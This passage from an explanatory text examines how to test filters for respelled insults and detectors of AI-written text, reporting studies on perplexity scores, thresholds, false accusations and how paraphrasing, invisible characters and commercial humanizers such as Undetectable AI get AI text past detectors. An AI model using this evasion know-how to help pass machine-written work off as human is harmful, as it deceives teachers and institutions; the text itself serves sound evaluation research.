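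Testers can partly avoid the problem by keeping related examples in the same part of the data. When Firoozfar and colleagues trained two conventional classifiers on their posts, they put all the posts found with the same keyword in either the training set or the test set. The classifiers were right about 68% of the time, compared with 55% for always answering "not coded", so they had learned something general about coded posts, but not very much.

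Splitting the respellings by date gives a stricter test. A developer could train the filter on respellings first seen before January and test it on those first seen afterwards, then repeat this every few months. The drop in accuracy from old to new respellings would show how quickly the filter goes out of date. The developer also has to know when the language model's training data end, because those data may already include some of the "new" spellings.

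### What collected respellings leave out

Disguised text that researchers collect, such as forum posts, comes from people with real motives and a vocabulary they share with their readers. Volunteers who disguise a text because a researcher asked them to may have neither. But the researcher knows that the volunteers were trying to mislead the classifier, and how many failed. With collected text, the researcher has to infer both. "Turnyp" could be an evasion, a joke or a typing error, and its author is rarely available to ask.

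The respellings that nobody collected are a bigger problem. Suppose that users post 1,000 disguised insults and researchers find 600 of them, of which the filter catches 480. The measured recall is 80%. If the filter catches only 40 of the 400 that the researchers missed, its true recall is 52%. Such a gap is plausible because researchers and filters may rely on similar clues, such as sound and spelling, and so miss the same comments. Measured recall can also be too low if the filter blocks comments before they appear, because researchers who collect public posts will find only the ones that got through.

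A harmless experiment could fill some of these gaps. The tester would train a copy of the filter to block an invented insult, such as "turnip", then ask forum members to write comments that get the insult past the filter. They could try as often as they wanted and would see the result each time, as on the real forum. Other members, who had not been told the word, would say what each comment that got through meant. A third group would write about vegetables without being asked to disguise anything, to show how often the filter blocks innocent comments. Because the tester would know what every writer intended, they could count the filter's failures.

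## Testing detectors of AI-written text against rewriting

Readers can confirm that a respelled insult is still an insult, but they can't confirm by reading an essay that a language model wrote it, because that depends on how the essay was produced. Rewriting makes the question harder. One student may ask a chatbot for an essay and reword every sentence herself, and another may write his own essay and have a chatbot reword it. People can reasonably disagree about which essay is AI-written, so a tester has to choose a definition before calculating any error rate.

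### What the detectors measure

Many detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model, as the smoothness detectors did with altered documents. If the model gives the n words of a text probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the text's perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model assigns three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product of the probabilities is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had to choose among four equally likely words each time. Language models tend to write words to which they assign high probability, so their texts usually have low perplexity. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) used GPT-2, a small early model, to measure the perplexity of answers that people and ChatGPT gave to the same questions. The median was 44 for people's answers and 11 for ChatGPT's.

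Perplexity also depends on the subject, so newer methods correct for the perplexity expected of a model's text in that context. Fast-DetectGPT compares the text's words with others the model might have put in the same places. Binoculars divides the text's perplexity by the perplexity one model assigns to another model's predictions.

Other detectors learn from examples labelled as human or AI writing. Baidya and colleagues trained five of these and measured their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. AUROC ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. All five detectors reached at least 0.994 on new texts from the collection they had learned from, but one did little better than guessing on a second collection.

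### How a threshold turns scores into accusations

A detector gives each text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, set thresholds for nine detectors so that each flagged only the top-scoring 1% of one half of their human-written texts. On the other half, the detectors wrongly flagged 1.1% on average. In their larger test the first half had 720 texts, so each threshold depended on about seven of the highest-scoring ones. A tester who wanted a false positive rate of 0.1% would need many more human-written texts.

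Suppose a college receives 1,000 essays, 200 of them AI-written, and sets its detector's threshold to give 1% false positives. The detector will wrongly flag about 8 of the 800 students who wrote their own essays. If it detects 92% of the AI-written essays, it catches 184, and 4% of the 192 flags are wrong. If students' rewriting lowers detection to 20%, it catches only 40 but still wrongly flags 8 students, so 17% of the flags are wrong. As with detectors of disguise, the share of wrong flags would be higher if AI-written essays were rarer.

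Passing the check is also weaker evidence that a student wrote the essay when detection is poor. At 92% detection, 16 of the 808 unflagged essays are AI-written, or 2%. At 20% detection, 160 of the 952 unflagged essays are AI-written, or 17%. Since 20% of all the essays were AI-written, the college learns almost nothing from a pass at the lower detection rate.

AUROC can hide this loss because it averages over all thresholds. A detector may still rank most AI texts above most human texts even when few AI texts score higher than 99% of human texts.

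### Human text in a model's words

Detectors are commonly tested on human texts and texts that a model wrote from scratch. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, asked whether the results carry over to rewritten text. They started with 1,800 human-written news articles, stories and web pages of 150 to 500 words. For each one, four small open models each wrote a new text on the same topic, then rewrote both the human text and their own. The models were told to keep the meaning and change the wording and sentence structure where possible, with no mention of detectors.

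The following table shows the share of each kind of text that three detectors flagged at a 1% false positive rate. RADAR is a trained detector whose developers tried to make it resist paraphrasing.

| Detector | Model's own text | Model's text, rewritten by the same model | Human text, rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
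| RADAR | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% |

Two older trained detectors flagged less than 3% of every kind.

The results in the last column are poor whichever rule the detector is supposed to enforce, but the kind of error depends on the rule. If a college forbids any use of a chatbot, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars miss 69% and 85% of the students who had one rewrite their essay. If the college allows students to polish their own work with one, the same detectors wrongly flag 31% and 15% of those who do, although the threshold was supposed to limit false positives to 1%.

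Perrone and Romano recommend reporting each kind of text separately instead of combining them as "AI-involved". They also cite Dycke and colleagues' suggestion that testers state what share of a text's words must come from a model for it to count as AI-written.

It is less clear why a model's rewriting hides a text from detectors so much better when a person wrote the original. The rewrite may keep the details the person chose, which are harder for a model to predict. The models also changed the human texts more, with an average edit distance of 0.60, compared with 0.35 for their own texts, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1. This heavier rewriting may explain some of the difference. Length probably doesn't explain the difference, because the rewritten human texts averaged 227 words and the models' original texts 237.

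The problem seems to persist with newer models. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) compared passages from American government agencies with AI rewrites of them. On 38 passages rewritten by recent models, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.37 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.39. Both are below 0.5, so the detectors usually rated the rewrites as more human than the originals. The test was unusual because the models were told to write the stiff, hedged prose that people associate with chatbots.

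Some researchers try to detect the source of a text's ideas rather than the source of its wording. *Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to make two extra versions of each text, for example a summary that keeps the content and a template that keeps the phrasing. An existing detector scores all three versions, and a classifier combines the scores. On rewritten texts, this improved the AUROC of a strong existing detector by 22.3%. The paper counts a chatbot's ideas in a person's words as AI-written, which is a disputed choice. Its definitions don't cover a person's ideas in a chatbot's words, the case in which students are most likely to protest.

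### Rewriting both halves of the data

Many tests of rewriting alter only the AI texts and compare them with unaltered human ones, so they lack a control group of rewritten human texts. If rewritten AI texts get higher scores than before, the detector may have become better at recognising AI writing, or it may be reacting to rewriting, whoever wrote the original.

Shill and Nandi therefore altered both the human and the machine texts. Let H and M be the scores of the original human and machine texts, and Hₐ and Mₐ their scores after an alteration a. A one-sided test calculates AUROC(H, Mₐ), and a two-sided test calculates AUROC(Hₐ, Mₐ). Shill and Nandi also counted how many altered human texts scored above the original 1% threshold.

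One of the alterations was paraphrasing by DIPPER, a model built for that purpose. On the one-sided measure, Binoculars seemed to benefit, since its AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.93. On the two-sided measure, it fell to 0.81. The shares of texts flagged show why:

| Detector | AI texts, original | AI texts, paraphrased | Human texts, original | Human texts, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 68% | 1% | 14% |
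| Fast-DetectGPT | 69% | 59% | 1% | 20% |
| RADAR | 24% | 21% | 1% | 3% |

Paraphrasing helped some AI texts avoid detection and made many more human texts look machine-written. If 100 of the 800 honest students in the earlier example used a paraphrasing tool, Binoculars would wrongly flag about 14 of them and 7 of the other 700, for a total of 21 instead of 8.

Whether a flag rate is too high or too low also depends on how the rewritten texts are labelled. Shill and Nandi count the 14% as false accusations, so for them a lower rate would be better. Perrone and Romano found that Binoculars flagged 15% of the human texts that a model had rewritten, but they count this as detection and so consider the rate too low. The two studies used different texts and rewriting models, but their flag rates were similar.

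Inserting invisible characters produced the most extreme result. It raised the one-sided AUROC of the oldest kind of detector, which uses the average probability of the words, from 0.752 to 0.996. But the detector also flagged 98% of the human texts with the same characters, and its two-sided AUROC was 0.576. Few honest students would submit a text full of invisible characters, so the 98% is not an estimate of the false positive rate in a college. Removing the characters before scoring brought the false positive rate back to 1%.

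Shill and Nandi tested 162 combinations of detector and alteration across two collections. One-sided AUROC, measured with only the AI texts altered, rose in 39 combinations, but none showed a significant gain when the researchers altered the human texts too.

Shortening texts can also make a detector seem to improve. When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words, RADAR flagged 74% of the AI texts, up from 24%, but it also flagged 61% of the human ones. A college that set its threshold on full essays should not use that threshold on short exam answers.

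### Light and heavy rewriting

Baidya and colleagues had a small language model rewrite 200 ChatGPT answers from each of two collections. The first, light round varied the sentences and made the tone less formal. The second round rewrote the result more heavily and allowed minor grammatical errors. They used five trained detectors to compare each version with 200 human answers, which makes ten comparisons.

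After the light round, AUROC was higher than for the original answers in nine of the ten cases. The paper says this happened "without exception", but the AUROC of one detector, DistilBERT, fell from 0.990 to 0.951 on one collection. After the heavy round, AUROC was lower than for the originals in eight of the ten cases. On one collection, the share of AI answers flagged fell from 100% to 91% for RoBERTa and from 99.5% to 67.5% for DistilBERT.

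Baidya and colleagues suggest that the first result occurs because the rewriting model adds its own patterns, which make the text easier to detect. That is plausible, but they did not rewrite the human answers. If the same model added the same patterns to those, the advantage might disappear, as it did in the two-sided tests.

They also fixed the threshold at a score of 0.5 instead of setting it to give a chosen false positive rate. On the second collection, the DeBERTa detector flagged all the original AI answers, but it gave the human answers an average score of 0.85 out of 1, so it must have flagged most of those too.

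### A commercial humanizer against commercial detectors

The experiments so far used freely available detectors and rewriting that researchers set up themselves. Students can also pay for a humanizer, a ready-made tool that rewrites AI-written text so that detectors classify it as human writing. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested one humanizer, Undetectable AI, against two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*.

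They collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013–15, before chatbots were common. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made three AI versions of each. It rewrote the abstract alone, rewrote it with the full article available, and wrote a new abstract from the article. The researchers then put all the versions through the humanizer. With a threshold of 0.5, the detectors flagged the following shares:

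| Texts | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 0% | 14.9% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Rewritten from the abstract alone | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| All three AI versions | 80.6% | 86.5% | 55.8% | 61.6% |
| All three AI versions, humanized | 1.5% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 3.9% |

The false negative rate, the share of AI versions that a detector missed, was therefore at least 96% after humanizing. A slightly lower threshold would probably not have helped Pangram much, because its average score for humanized versions of the recent abstracts was only 0.03 to 0.04.

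Neither detector flagged any of the 306 older abstracts, so each one's true rate of false alarms on this kind of prose is probably below 1%. The flags on recent originals are harder to interpret, because some authors may have used a chatbot. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts and 2% of recent chemistry abstracts. It flagged no theology abstracts from 2013–15, so the subject alone does not explain the difference, but theologians' style could have changed for reasons other than chatbots.

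Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing is riskier for a student than using a humanizer to evade detection. The detectors did flag abstracts that Gemini rewrote far more often than humanized ones. However, Gemini was told to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. A student who asked a chatbot only to fix her commas might face a much lower risk.

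Undetectable AI did much worse in another test. Wang, Zhu and Chen analysed the October 2026 results of a public leaderboard of 11 commercial humanizers, each run on the same 33 AI-written texts, including essays, business emails and news articles. Seven commercial detectors gave each output a probability of being human-written. Undetectable AI averaged 0.13, while the best tool averaged 0.96. The two tests used different texts and detectors, and perhaps different versions or settings of the tool, so a success rate from one test may not hold in another.

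### What people do when they expect a detector

None of these results shows what students do. Perrone and Romano, Baidya and colleagues, and Shill and Nandi all used texts that programs had altered. Karr and colleagues tested a product that students can buy, but they ran it themselves and scored the unedited output. A student might correct the output, or check it with a free detector and try again. Other students might choose a poor tool or never think of using one.

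In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) watched 21 ordinary people use a chatbot to write short opinion pieces about remote work. He recruited most of them through his own social networks, and showed twelve of them a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their submission. He measured how much of each piece matched one of the chatbot's answers word for word, from 0 for no match to 1 for an exact copy. The average was 0.95 for people who had seen the notice and 0.98 for the others. Most people evidently pasted the chatbot's text whether or not they expected a detector.

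Tabach also showed 251 judges pairs of these pieces, one from each group, and asked which one a human had written. The judges chose the warned writer's piece in 54% of 1,999 comparisons. His p-value of 0.0002 is probably too small because the comparisons all reuse the same 41 texts. The writers risked nothing if the tool caught them, whereas a student facing expulsion has more reason to try hard.

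The share of people who try to evade a detector nevertheless seems to matter as much as how well evasion works, judging by the overlap scores. Suppose 150 of the college's 200 AI-written essays come straight from a chatbot and 50 have gone through a humanizer. If the detector catches 92% of the unaltered essays and 4% of the humanized ones, it catches 140 essays, or 70%. If all 200 students used the humanizer, the detector would catch 8, which is also the number of honest students it wrongly flags.

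There is less evidence about people who edit AI text by hand. Bao and colleagues included human editing among the six kinds of rewriting they tested, which is closer to what a student might do than running a script. But their 22.3% improvement combines hand-edited texts with texts rewritten by commercial tools and language models, so it doesn't show how well hand editing works.

*Style as a Confound* (2026) examined a much larger collection of real edits to human writing, comparing 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. False positive rates differed widely between detectors on the same texts, and editing raised some detectors' scores while lowering others'. A researcher who pays for help with her English may therefore become more or less likely to be accused of using AI, depending on which detector a journal uses.

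### What humanizers do to the facts

Getting past a detector is of limited use to a student if the rewriting introduces errors. Wang, Zhu and Chen checked whether the leaderboard's humanized texts preserved numbers, names and quoted phrases. Twenty of the 33 source texts contained at least one of these details. Each humanizer changed or dropped at least one detail in between 35% and 65% of those 20 texts.

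The tools altered quotations most often, and none kept more than four of the 15 quoted phrases word for word. But only six of the 15 were statements by named people. The others were things like sample sentences for a cover letter, which a writer can reword without making the text false. Excluding quotations, the tools altered numbers or names in 11% to 58% of the texts.

The researchers found these changes with a program that sometimes flags changes wrongly and sometimes misses real ones. An AI system audited 20 pairs of texts and agreed with 26 of the 31 changes the program had flagged, but no person checked the results. In one case the program missed, "rest 2–3 days before the event" became "take it easy the day before", and the program counted the number as preserved because a 2 appeared elsewhere in the text.

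Tools that evaded detectors better tended to preserve fewer details, but the correlation was −0.46 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.65 to 0.08, so there may be no real relationship. One tool, Undetectable AI, changed a number or name in 6 of 19 texts, and its output still usually failed to pass for human.

Rewriting can also leave most of the facts intact. An open humanizer that Wang, Zhu and Chen ran on government texts lost less than 3% of the numbers and about 1% of the names at worst. But it reworded at least two thirds of the quotations, despite instructions to leave them unchanged.

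As with rewriting to hide a human author, evasion succeeds only if the text also keeps its essential facts. A humanizer might get 96 of 100 essays past a detector but change a number or name in 32 of the 100. If the two outcomes are unrelated, about 65 essays would pass the detector with their names and numbers unchanged. The number could be higher if students correct the rewrite before handing it in.
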